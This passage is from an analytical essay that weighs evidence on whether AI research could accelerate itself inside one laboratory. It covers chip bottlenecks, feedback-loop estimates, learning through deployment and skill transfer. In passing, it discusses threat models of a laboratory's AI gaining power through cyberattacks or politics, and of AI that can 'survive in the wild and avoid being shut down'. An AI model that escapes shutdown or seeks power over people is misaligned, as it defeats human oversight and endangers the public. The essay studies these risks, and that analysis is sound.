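| Linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Boolean satisfiability (a standard problem in logic) | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. For computer vision, the most relevant field, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI measured research effort in that field by counting paper authors, who vary a lot in skill and commitment. The chess, logic and linear programming methods mostly don't use deep learning, the technique behind current AI, so they are weaker evidence about a modern laboratory.

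Eth and Davidson then adjust the range upwards. The estimates mostly cover the efficiency of training and leave out gains from work done after training, such as better prompts and tools. Including those gains might double r, and including improvements that let AI do entirely new things might double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess becomes about 1 to 4, before any allowance for fixed chips. Adjusting upwards is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is based on judgement rather than measurement.

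In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett interpret the same evidence more cautiously. They think a runaway loop is "about as likely as not" if researcher effort is the only input, but they argue that other inputs most likely matter too.

### Experiments need chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. During the years used to estimate r, laboratories added researchers and chips together, so some of the progress attributed to the researchers may have come from the extra experiments. Erdil and Barnett point out that, of the fields Epoch AI studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. They admit that this coincidence can't show how much researchers need the experiments. If researchers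 need them badly, a laboratory with a million AI scientists and no new chips would soon have a long queue for its computers.

How bad the queue gets depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of chips almost without limit. Below 1, the scarce input limits output. The usual formula, a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, combines the two inputs into research effort:

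F = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the computing power available for experiments, L is research labour from people and AI together, γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power, between 0 and 1, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The symbol ρ (rho) is only shorthand.

With equal weights (γ = 0.5) and σ = 0.7, ρ is about −0.43. In units where K, L and F all start at 1, if research labour grows a hundredfold while the stock of chips stays fixed, L^ρ falls from 1 to about 0.14 and the bracket falls from 1 to about 0.57. Raising the bracket to the power 1/ρ, or about −2.33, gives 3.7, so a hundred times more research labour produces 3.7 times the output. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and output approaches about 5. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1 − γ), and with equal weights output grows with the square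 root of labour.

| Research labour, with chips fixed | Research output if σ = 0.7 | Research output if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 3.7 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 times | 32 times |
| Unlimited | 5.0 times | Unlimited |

The equal weights are an assumption. If experiments carried two thirds of the weight, the ceiling at 0.7 would drop from 5 to 2.6, and if they carried one third it would rise to about 13.

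When σ is below 1, fixed chips put a ceiling on research effort. Whitfill and Wu show that progress can then run away only if φ is above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They find this implausible, partly because a constant staff of human researchers could then have caused runaway progress without AI. When σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r depends on the weights. With equal weights, r has to exceed 2 rather than 1, so the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision would be too low. When σ is above 1, the original condition holds.

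A fivefold ceiling still allows much faster research. The fictional OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs at four times its normal speed in March 2027 and ten times in June. On fixed chips, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, it would exceed the fourfold speed but never reach tenfold. Even the fivefold speed wouldn't last, because research effort would stay constant at the ceiling while each improvement got harder to find.

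### How far does a figure from factories carry over?

Erdil and Barnett took the figure of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of how easily capital replaces labour in American manufacturing. They used it as an example because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. The figure has some value as a starting point, because extra workers are of limited use without extra equipment in much of the economy, and AI research is unlikely to be entirely exempt.

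Manufacturing data can't show whether the elasticity for a laboratory is closer to 0.7 or 0.9. A researcher who is short of computing time can think harder about which experiment to run, whereas a factory worker can't make up for a missing press that way. The example also applies the formula to a hundredfold change in labour with nothing else changing, and over that range small differences in the elasticity can have large effects. At 0.9 instead of 0.7, the ceiling on research output is about 500 times its starting level instead of five, although a hundredfold increase in labour still gives only about 7.5 times the output.

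Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries and coding tools have already automated much of the programming that research requires, yet scientific progress has not exploded. This shows that when only part of research is automated, the remaining work can still limit its pace. It is weaker evidence about full automation, and they concede that it reveals little about experiments in particular and that their evidence is too poor to rule out an elasticity of 1 or more in AI research. But they think a takeoff driven by software alone should be considered unlikely until there is better evidence.

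### Can researchers get by with fewer chips?

Eth and Davidson anticipated the objection and offer several replies. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments each year. Researchers can run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Abundant AI labour could also choose experiments better, catch bugs before a run starts and stop a run as soon as the answer is clear. Laboratories could also move towards work that needs little computing power, such as improving prompts and tools.

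Whitfill and Wu's analysis weakens the first two replies. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the laboratory's best model, more efficient software doesn't increase the number the laboratory can run, because it reduces the compute each experiment needs but also makes the best model larger in effect. Extrapolating from experiments a thousandth of the size would let the laboratory run a thousand times as many, but that is a one-time gain. It doesn't change the condition for a runaway loop unless the AI keeps getting better at extrapolating. Better choice of experiments is harder to dismiss because it could improve with every generation of AI, though nobody knows by how much.

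Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed stock of chips would slow AI research, and they add a less familiar reason. Whenever laboratories got more computing power, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, and those were often easy to find. With fixed chips, there would be fewer of these easy discoveries. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r from between 1 and 4 to between 0.5 and 2, so the range now extends to both sides of the dividing line at 1.

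Training time is another obstacle, because the largest models take months to train and a laboratory that must wait for each generation can't improve its AI every few days. Eth and Davidson reply that the laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. They put the chance of a software explosion on fixed hardware at between 30% and 60% if nobody intervenes. Davidson and Houlden simulate such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, but their results depend on the same uncertain r, and on guesses about the initial speed-up and the distance to the limits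 of software.

### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one for AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that responds by buying much more computing power per employee can easily substitute computing for researchers, while one that hardly changes the mix needs the two in fixed proportions. The elasticity is the percentage increase in computing power per employee for each 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages.

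Their simpler version gives an elasticity of 2.58. In the equal-weights example, a hundredfold increase in labour would then raise output about 35 times, so a fixed stock of chips would not be a great obstacle. The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. Each of these experiments takes more computing power as models grow, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour adds no output without extra experiments.

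So the same data support either conclusion, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data are also sparse, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of what each company used to train its models. That assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

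Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assume an intermediate elasticity of 1 and give computing power a weight of about two thirds. They estimate that each year software efficiency has tripled, while laboratories' computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.7 and their labour by a factor of about 2.3. Dividing the growth of efficiency by the weighted growth of the inputs gives a return just under 1, even with chips growing. On fixed chips only labour can grow, and its weight is about one third, so the return falls to roughly 0.3. The loop would then die out, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the manufacturing figure.

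These numbers come from averages over a few fast-changing years, and Ho and Whitfill do not consider them conclusive. They want laboratories to run direct tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Such tests would be expensive but more informative than another regression on 27 observations.

### Other weak links

Automated researchers might lack more than chips. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that AI will become central to AI development without setting off a runaway loop. He expects progress to look, in hindsight, more linear than exponential. AI is good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers combine many improvements and avoid damaging the model elsewhere. Extra agents also add less and less,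 because similar models propose similar ideas and people still have to direct the agents. Many researchers can use three or four agents at once and some can use 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 tasks a day. Finally, people will keep arguing over who gets the computing budget, and no company is likely to hand AI billions of dollars' worth of chips for unsupervised experiments.

Lambert illustrates the limit on parallel work with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design under which the part of a job that can't be sped up caps the speedup of the whole. If people must do 5% of the work at their old speed, research can go at most 20 times faster. Eth and Davidson are more hopeful about the same arithmetic, noting that when AI does 95% of the tasks, the human staff can put 20 times as much effort into the rest. On both accounts, research can speed up a great deal before full automation,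 but runaway acceleration is possible only afterward.

Lambert's argument is therefore mainly a reason to think that full automation isn't close. It applies less to what would happen afterwards, when AI would itself supply the judgement that he thinks is missing. His prediction that the present era will last "a few years" is compatible with this later change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the same issue formally, with better technology yielding more research per chip and shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. The model excludes the shortage of chips for experiments and training, so it can show when AI labour replaces human labour in research but not whether the laboratory then runs out of computing power.

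In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply the idea to the whole American economy. They model output as a chain of tasks with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so that output depends heavily on the tasks done worst, which they call weak links. Automation helps because it moves a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity has grown at least five percentage points a year faster. They calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, nearly all American productivity growth since then would not have happened.

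They then simulate a future in which automation spreads through both ordinary production and research. Growth accelerates for at least 75 years, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The results over that period are nearly the same whether machines eventually take over every task, which leads to explosive growth, or people keep a few tasks permanently.

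Jones and Tonetti warn that the draft's numbers are very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation has advanced. More importantly for a laboratory, they calibrated the model to past automation in the American economy, where new machines took decades to spread. Their result is a good reason not to expect a sudden jump in national output, but it doesn't rule out one organisation automating its own few hundred kinds of task in a few years, though any remaining tasks would still be weak links.

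### Is the loop already sustaining itself?

In September 2026, nine economists tried to measure the whole loop without first settling how well chips and researchers substitute for each other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draw AI progress as a diagram of arrows. One arrow runs from AI capability to research effort, another from research effort to software efficiency, and another from efficiency back to capability. Each arrow has an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop gives its strength, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

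R × E × C > 1

- R is the return to research, the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort.
- E is the response of research effort to AI capability.
- C is the response of AI capability to software efficiency.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. They use 1 for R, because software efficiency and the main research inputs have both been tripling each year. They use 6.5 for C, which means a 15% gain in software efficiency adds about one point to the index. The remaining number, E, then has to be at least 0.15. That is, each extra point must make research about 15% more productive, which makes the software about 15% more efficient and so adds the next point.

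There is hardly any direct evidence on E, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which is still below the 15% needed for the loop to sustain itself. Reaching 15% would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

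Several things suggest that 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain. Research as a whole also speeds up less than the engineers do, because experiments still take time and chips. And the survey was about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain were only twofold, near the top of what technical workers reported in a separate survey, each point would be worth about 4%.

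The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency improves threefold each year, but they list estimates as high as tenfold. If tenfold were right and nothing else changed, R would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, below their 9%. But laboratories have lately been devoting much more computing power to AI that writes research code, so research effort may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. The finding that the loop is too weak looks right for the period since early 2025, mostly because the reported gains are probably inflated, but the margin is much less certain than the two percentages suggest.

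It is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues expect E to rise, and their result doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. METR, where Cunningham works, measures what AI systems can do. The two had looked for bottlenecks that would make an acceleration die out, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any.

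If an acceleration does start, it may not last or spread. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the total would only halve, and progress would then stall. An acceleration could also be narrow. The loop needs AI that is good at improving algorithms, and such AI might be no better at running a business or advising a general. A laboratory could then make rapid progress by its own measures while gaining less power over others than its pace of research suggested.

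### Where more chips come from

Cunningham and colleagues also consider loops that run through the economy. Better AI earns money, the money buys chips and data, and these produce better AI. These loops add to the strength of the software loop, so the whole system can accelerate even when software on fixed chips would not. The economic loops are slower because they require physical production.

In the production function, when the elasticity is below 1 and AI labour is practically unlimited, research output grows only in proportion to the chips available for experiments, however many more AI scientists the laboratory runs. In the example with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, output is five times its starting level on the original chips and ten times on twice as many. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI could relieve the chip shortage only if companies used it throughout the semiconductor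 supply chain, and probably in the industries that serve it, which would already be adoption on a large scale.

But the laboratory may not need AI to have spread that far. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity for AI already doubles about every seven months, with chip factories run much as they are today. A laboratory that keeps its share of that capacity has a growing stock of chips, and it could get more by outbidding its rivals. If chips limit its research, the laboratory needs the outside economy to keep building them and to supply electricity and money, whether or not most firms have found a use for AI.

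## Must AI be used in the world before it can become much more capable?

Even with all the chips it wanted, a laboratory might not have enough experience for its AI to learn from. This is Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to the idea that AI could transform the world from inside a laboratory. Today's language models learned largely from text that people had already put on the internet. In his slides, Narayanan writes that this stage is over and that AI now "needs to learn by doing". If it has to do that in hospitals, law firms and shops, a laboratory can't get far ahead of them, however fast its own research goes.

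### The loop between use and improvement

In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how products improve through use. With a self-driving car, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The company tests the car in conditions that it can handle fairly safely, and the car makes mistakes that nobody foresaw.
2. Engineers use the records of those mistakes to build a better version.
3. The better version can drive in harder conditions, which gives the company more realistic data.
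4. The company expands the next round of testing, but only as far as safety allows, because a mistake could kill somebody.

The loop has to start with real use because developers are bad at predicting failures. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent successes in testing were cases that doctors had already spotted. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay by Steve Newman about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, describes a less serious surprise, in which Waymo's self-driving cars crowded into a parking lot at night and started honking at one another.

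Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. It needed little more than a description of the game and enough computing power, and within hours it played better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice, but this took more than two decades. AlphaZero could lose millions of games without harming anyone, and the rules of chess determined who won each game.

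A hypothetical example shows why the fourth step matters so much. Suppose a company tests a car in year-long rounds, starting with 10,000 miles, and the car is ready for general use after a round of 10 million miles. If the company can safely double the distance each year, it needs eleven years. If it could multiply the distance by ten, it would need four. AlphaZero's rounds took almost no time, and only computing power limited how fast they could grow.

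Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, and firms are reluctant to share sensitive data with AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the loop to run separately in each industry, and for complex tasks in each organisation, so lessons from one hospital may not help another. Progress beyond existing human knowledge may be even slower, because testing a drug or an economic policy means experimenting on people, and societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

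This is a good account of why AI products take so long. But Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish products from methods, the general techniques behind them, and accept that methods might improve suddenly. A laboratory that doesn't plan to sell an AI travel agent doesn't need to make one reliable. Their argument applies to such a laboratory only if they make the stronger claim that general ability also depends on use in the world.

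### Can a laboratory build strong AGI?

Narayanan and Kapoor make a version of this stronger claim when they predict that nobody will build strong AGI in a laboratory. They support the prediction in the joint essay published by Asterisk by calling strong AGI "a joint property of the system and its environment".

The idea has a longer history in philosophy. In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include other agents, language and tools. Changing the context will generally change the agent's performance. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* concludes that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect, because AI's impact depends so heavily on the environment they design for it.

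It doesn't follow that AGI has to be built through wide use. Whether a key opens a door depends on both the key and the lock, but a locksmith who has the lock's measurements can cut the key in a workshop. Similarly, a laboratory might build a system that works in many environments if it had enough information about them. Narayanan and Kapoor must therefore also assume that laboratories lack this information and can get it only through use. That assumption is about data, and the dispute over it would be much the same without the definition of AGI.

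The definition also creates a problem for their own position. If ability depends on the environment, an AI system could be outstanding at research in the laboratory where it was developed and mediocre elsewhere. It would be a poor candidate for strong AGI, but it might still speed up AI research a great deal.

### Could AI learn from far fewer examples?

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. Any natural limit on how fast one can learn to drive must therefore allow learning at least this quickly. The group suggests that self-driving cars took decades probably because current AI uses data inefficiently, and it sees no reason why future AI should remain inefficient. It treats data efficiency as a quantity that can improve along with other abilities, with no special barrier at the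 human level.

The example shows that learning to drive doesn't require two decades of driving, but it may not show how to avoid real-world experience. A teenager starting driving lessons has already spent about sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. The lessons are short because so much of that earlier learning carries over. An AI system might have an equivalent, but it would need a rich enough source of general experience.

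Better data efficiency would shorten the loop. In the invented example, a car that needed a hundredth of the data would be ready after a round of 100,000 miles. With doubling, that takes four more rounds after the first instead of ten. However, somebody would still have to show that the car was safe. By a standard rule of statistics, a company needs about 3 million miles without a serious accident to be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million miles, however quickly the car learned. A laboratory that uses AI on its own experiments can skip most such proof, since a failed experiment mainly uses up time and computing power.

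Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that one breakthrough will make AI learn efficiently everywhere. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, raises a more basic problem, which is that even a thousandfold gain in efficiency won't help a laboratory that has no relevant data. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, getting AI to its present level at programming would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He argues that AI companies are in roughly that position for most jobs, because they have plenty of writing *about* the job but few records of people doing it. Programming is the main exception because the code is the work itself.

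Reed admits that this is partly a guess. He probably understates how much a model can learn from descriptions, since people learn from textbooks too, although they usually practise afterwards. But he identifies a gap in the case for rapid progress. Economists measure software efficiency mostly by how much computing power a result takes. A laboratory could triple that efficiency every year without its models getting any better at learning from scarce data.

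### The laboratory as its own test site

AI research is a real task, and laboratories have plenty of it for AI to practise on. A training run produces a measurable result, a program passes or fails its tests, and the people who notice faults work in the same company as the people who can fix them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this kind of use. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots into their editors. In 2025 and 2026, they had agents that could write and edit entire files. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), which discusses Anthropic's account, reports that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but that choosing which problems to work on was still a bottleneck. Both claims come from Anthropic, which knows its own work better than outsiders do but has an interest in how that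 work is seen.

The split between doing research and directing it fits the idea that AI learns fastest from quick feedback. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly argues that current systems are strongest in fields where feedback is plentiful and easy to read. Technologik is less sure that they will create new paradigms. A researcher may need years to find out whether a new line of work was worthwhile. That wait would still happen mostly inside the laboratory, so slow feedback would delay the laboratory without making it depend on hospitals or banks.

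Reed's objection to what this process produces rests on Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed imagines a future model, Claude 8, trying to work out whether its new algorithm has made Claude 9 better at becoming president of the United States. Claude 8 has only a test of that ability, and a higher score might only mean that Claude 9 is better at the test. The laboratory can check directly whether its AI is improving at AI research, but it has much weaker evidence about anything that happens outside the laboratory, and AI trained against weak evidence may get better at the wrong things.

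### Data from existing users

An AI company with a popular chatbot can also draw experience from its users' conversations. In 2025 the AI Futures Project put ChatGPT's traffic at a few hundred million conversations a day, and asked how data-efficient a model would have to be to learn something useful from them. At 300 million a day, a company would collect about 110 billion a year. Even if only one in a million contained a useful lesson about, say, managing a difficult employee, that would be about 110,000 lessons.

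A typical chatbot conversation doesn't show whether the answer worked, though. A lawyer might ask for help with a contract and never return to say whether it held up in court. Users also reveal the faults of the model they use, which may be quite different from those of a newer model that the company uses only internally. Agents that carry out whole tasks should produce better records than chatbots, because some can observe whether the task succeeded.

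This reply relies on data that exist because hundreds of millions of people have already adopted AI. A laboratory that had used its AI only internally from the start would not have them. The reply therefore supports only a weaker claim, that early, shallow public use may be enough to train a system which the laboratory then keeps to itself. *AI 2027* fits this claim, since OpenBrain sells Agent-1 to the public while it develops Agent-2 in private. The weaker claim still seriously challenges the diffusion-first view, because people can chat with a model for years before their employers reorganise anything around it.

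### What would change their minds?

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan tried to find observations that would distinguish their views. Cotra asked how far training on easily collected material, such as games, code, simulations and a company's own internal work, might transfer to messier tasks. She gave booking flights as an example, but cared more about whether an AI could make money, survive in the wild and avoid being shut down.

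Narayanan agreed that substantial transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. He added that the cost of errors matters as well as the difficulty of collecting data. A tool that writes research reports is more useful than one that shops, partly because a bad paragraph is cheaper than a bad purchase. He named several other results that would move him:

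- **A slow, expensive agent that is reliable.** Cotra asked about one that could plan a wedding but cost too much to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- **A real-world skill developed purely or mostly in a laboratory.** His examples were driving, wedding planning, and drafting an effective legal complaint after talking to the client.
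- **A general personal assistant by 2025 or 2026.** It would have to send emails and book flights well enough, straight out of the box, that people would want to use it.
- **Broad trust in AI inside the AI companies.** Cotra described systems working at the level of a team leader, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money.

Cotra could not offer an equally clear test in the other direction. She had looked for good measurements of how efficiently AI learns and found none, because outsiders don't know what a model has already seen in training. One test gave models a phrasebook for a language absent from their training data, but it stopped well short of fluency, which both of them wanted to see.

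They also disagreed about why agents were unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", where a system can do a task but not consistently enough for people to rely on it. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), the two have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy. Cotra suspected that the gap came from one or two missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and learning from little data. If AI reached human level at those, it might become reliable without years of collecting failures. Narayanan answered that he expected a long delay, but that it was "not logically required".

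Cotra thought the companies were hoping that training on video games would reduce the number of real-world examples needed to train an AI lawyer or engineer. By her rough numbers, ten million attempts at games might reduce it from 10 million to 10,000. The companies would still need a source for those 10,000 long, realistic examples.

Cotra and Narayanan ended up agreeing on much of the policy but on little about the pace of change. Cotra worried most that companies would use AI almost entirely for further research, earn just enough money to continue, and then release a system far more flexible than anything people had prepared for. Narayanan thought this unlikely because much of the learning has to happen through deployment, and he expected the effects on everyone else to be gradual whatever happened inside the companies. Both wanted the companies to be transparent enough to show which view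 was right.

### How far does training carry over?

Studies from 2026 provide some evidence on transfer, but little on the points that matter most to the dispute. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) tested transfer within programming. The researchers further trained an existing coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code, using reinforcement learning on 1,700 tasks built by experts. In 1,000 tasks the model had to change a real code repository, and in the other 700 it had to produce something in a working computer environment. Hidden tests graded the results.

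The model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On SWE-Marathon, where each task is a software build lasting several hours, it went from solving one task in 20 to solving five, using a tool-use program that the researchers had not used in training. Four more successes in 20 tasks are weak evidence alone, but luck is a less likely explanation for gains on all six benchmarks. The model's behaviour changed in ways that the training tasks and their grading favoured, which suggests that it learned working habits useful across programming. The study doesn't show that those habits would help outside programming, for example in a legal negotiation.

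*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) is more relevant to the question. It separately varied the prompts a model trained on and the source of its reward. The source was either a verifier, which checks whether an answer is right, or a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers according to preferences learned from data. Training on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But on open-ended tasks, training with a verifier plateaued whatever the prompts, and further gains required a reward model.

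This weakens the hope that training AI on mathematics and code alone would also give it good judgement. It is a smaller problem for laboratories in general, since they can run a reward model without releasing anything. But a reward model passes on the preferences in its training data, including the mistakes, so Reed's worry about optimising for a poor measure applies. The experiments also used small models that gave single answers, and much larger systems carrying out long tasks may behave differently.

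Reed takes the industry's behavior as evidence that AI skills transfer weakly from one task to another. He cites a description by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, of one engineer spending about a week on an environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. He reasons that if skills carried over easily, companies wouldn't need to buy them one at a time. This is suggestive, but companies might also pay for such work because it improves a product quickly, even if skills transferred fairly well.

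Benchmark scores can't settle the matter either. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks can overstate and understate what AI does in use, because they favour tasks that are precisely specified, automatically graded and short. They propose supplementing benchmarks with long, messy, real tasks and having people study a few attempts closely. Such tests would be much better evidence on transfer, although a few attempts can't show how often a system fails.

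Both camps expect AI to remain strangely strong at some tasks and weak at others. In their joint essay, they wrote that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but that none of them would be much surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The *AI 2027* team thinks such flaws will probably disappear within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to last much longer.

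### Which skills could a laboratory teach?

Newman's distinction between the laboratory and life is easier to apply to particular skills than to intelligence as a whole. The sorting of skills below is a judgement based on the arguments so far, and no experiment has tested it.

| Skill | Practice available inside a laboratory | What outside use would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Very good, since software can check formal proofs | Almost nothing |
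| Coding | Very good, with automatic tests and expert staff | Other firms' old systems and unwritten requirements |
| Running AI experiments | Good, though limited by chips and time | Little |
| Choosing research directions | Real but slow | Evidence of which abilities matter elsewhere |
| Hacking | Good, against copies of common software | Unfamiliar networks and live defenders |
| Management | Limited to one unusual company and its AI agents | Other kinds of staff, customers and crises |
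| Negotiation and politics | Mostly rehearsal with staff or other AI systems | Opponents with hidden aims and something to lose |
| Physical work | Simulations and a limited number of robots | Varied conditions, wear and accidents |

Speeding up AI research mostly requires coding, mathematics and experiments, along with some ability to choose research directions. AI can practise all of these in a laboratory, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is weakest for AI research. The objection is stronger when the laboratory tries to use better AI to gain power over other people. A cyberattack might require little more than AI can learn on the laboratory's own computers, but winning a war or steering a government would require several of the skills at the bottom of the table.

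Reed's argument against simulation applies most strongly to those skills. He argues that no simulator can contain the preferences of millions of voters or customers, because some of that information doesn't exist until people have to choose. He compares this to playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he spends weeks planning a strategy that becomes useless almost as soon as the other players start to move.

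There are two ways around the problem. People could supply the skills the AI lacks. For example, a government that already has generals and diplomats could use an AI system that is brilliant at research and weapons design but has never negotiated anything. Alternatively, the AI could leave the laboratory with only an exceptional ability to learn, and pick up the remaining skills as it works. Reed doubts that researchers could develop that ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. A laboratory has many problems available, in dozens of sciences and programming languages, but whether they are varied enough depends on the same unanswered question about transfer. An AI system that learned politics on the job would also make its early mistakes in front of people who could respond to them.

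## Would ordinary businesses be automated first?

Businesses might automate much of their own work before any laboratory automates its research, even though a laboratory can give its AI plenty of practice at the coding, mathematics and experiments that make up most of AI research. An AI good enough to replace a researcher may also be good enough to replace most office workers, and the laboratory has to sell something to pay for its chips. If either reason is strong enough, people will live through widespread automation before anything decisive happens inside a laboratory.

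### What research contributes to growth

The argument about skills comes from the Epoch AI essay in which Erdil and Barnett also questioned the software feedback loop. They were responding to the view that AI will benefit the world mainly by speeding up research, a view they find, in varying degrees, in the writings and interviews of the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Erdil and Barnett start with US labour productivity, or output per hour of work, which grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that privately funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that. Public research has a much smaller budget but probably benefits outsiders more, so they credit it with another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research explain about 20% of the growth. Around half came from giving workers more and better equipment,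 and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

They conclude that AI would create far more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They also estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output about five times as much as a 1% increase in research. But they accept that an AI used only for research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot for a country that grows at 2 or 3%.

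These figures are a reasonable guide to where most of the economic value lies, but a weaker one to what an AI company will do first. Erdil and Barnett argue that firms have little incentive to use AI for research because most of the benefit goes to others. That is true of much research, but an AI company that finds a better training method and keeps it secret gets much of the benefit itself.

### Could AI replace a researcher but not an accountant?

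Erdil and Barnett tested the impression that research is the kind of work reasoning models should be good at. They took 14 tasks that O*NET, an American survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged that six need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic and mathematics. Those six included writing articles and applying for grants. The other eight included preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials and operating electron microscopes. Of the five most important tasks, only one needed abstract reasoning alone.

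The labels are the authors' own guesses, and some are debatable, but medical research clearly involves a lot of work with hands and equipment. An AI that replaced a medical scientist entirely would also have to run long projects, use ordinary software and coordinate with colleagues. A system that could do all this could do most other jobs too. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect companies to automate a large share of conventional jobs before AI fully takes over research. They think the public will have lived through several waves of job losses and changed its mind about AI by the time AI transforms science.

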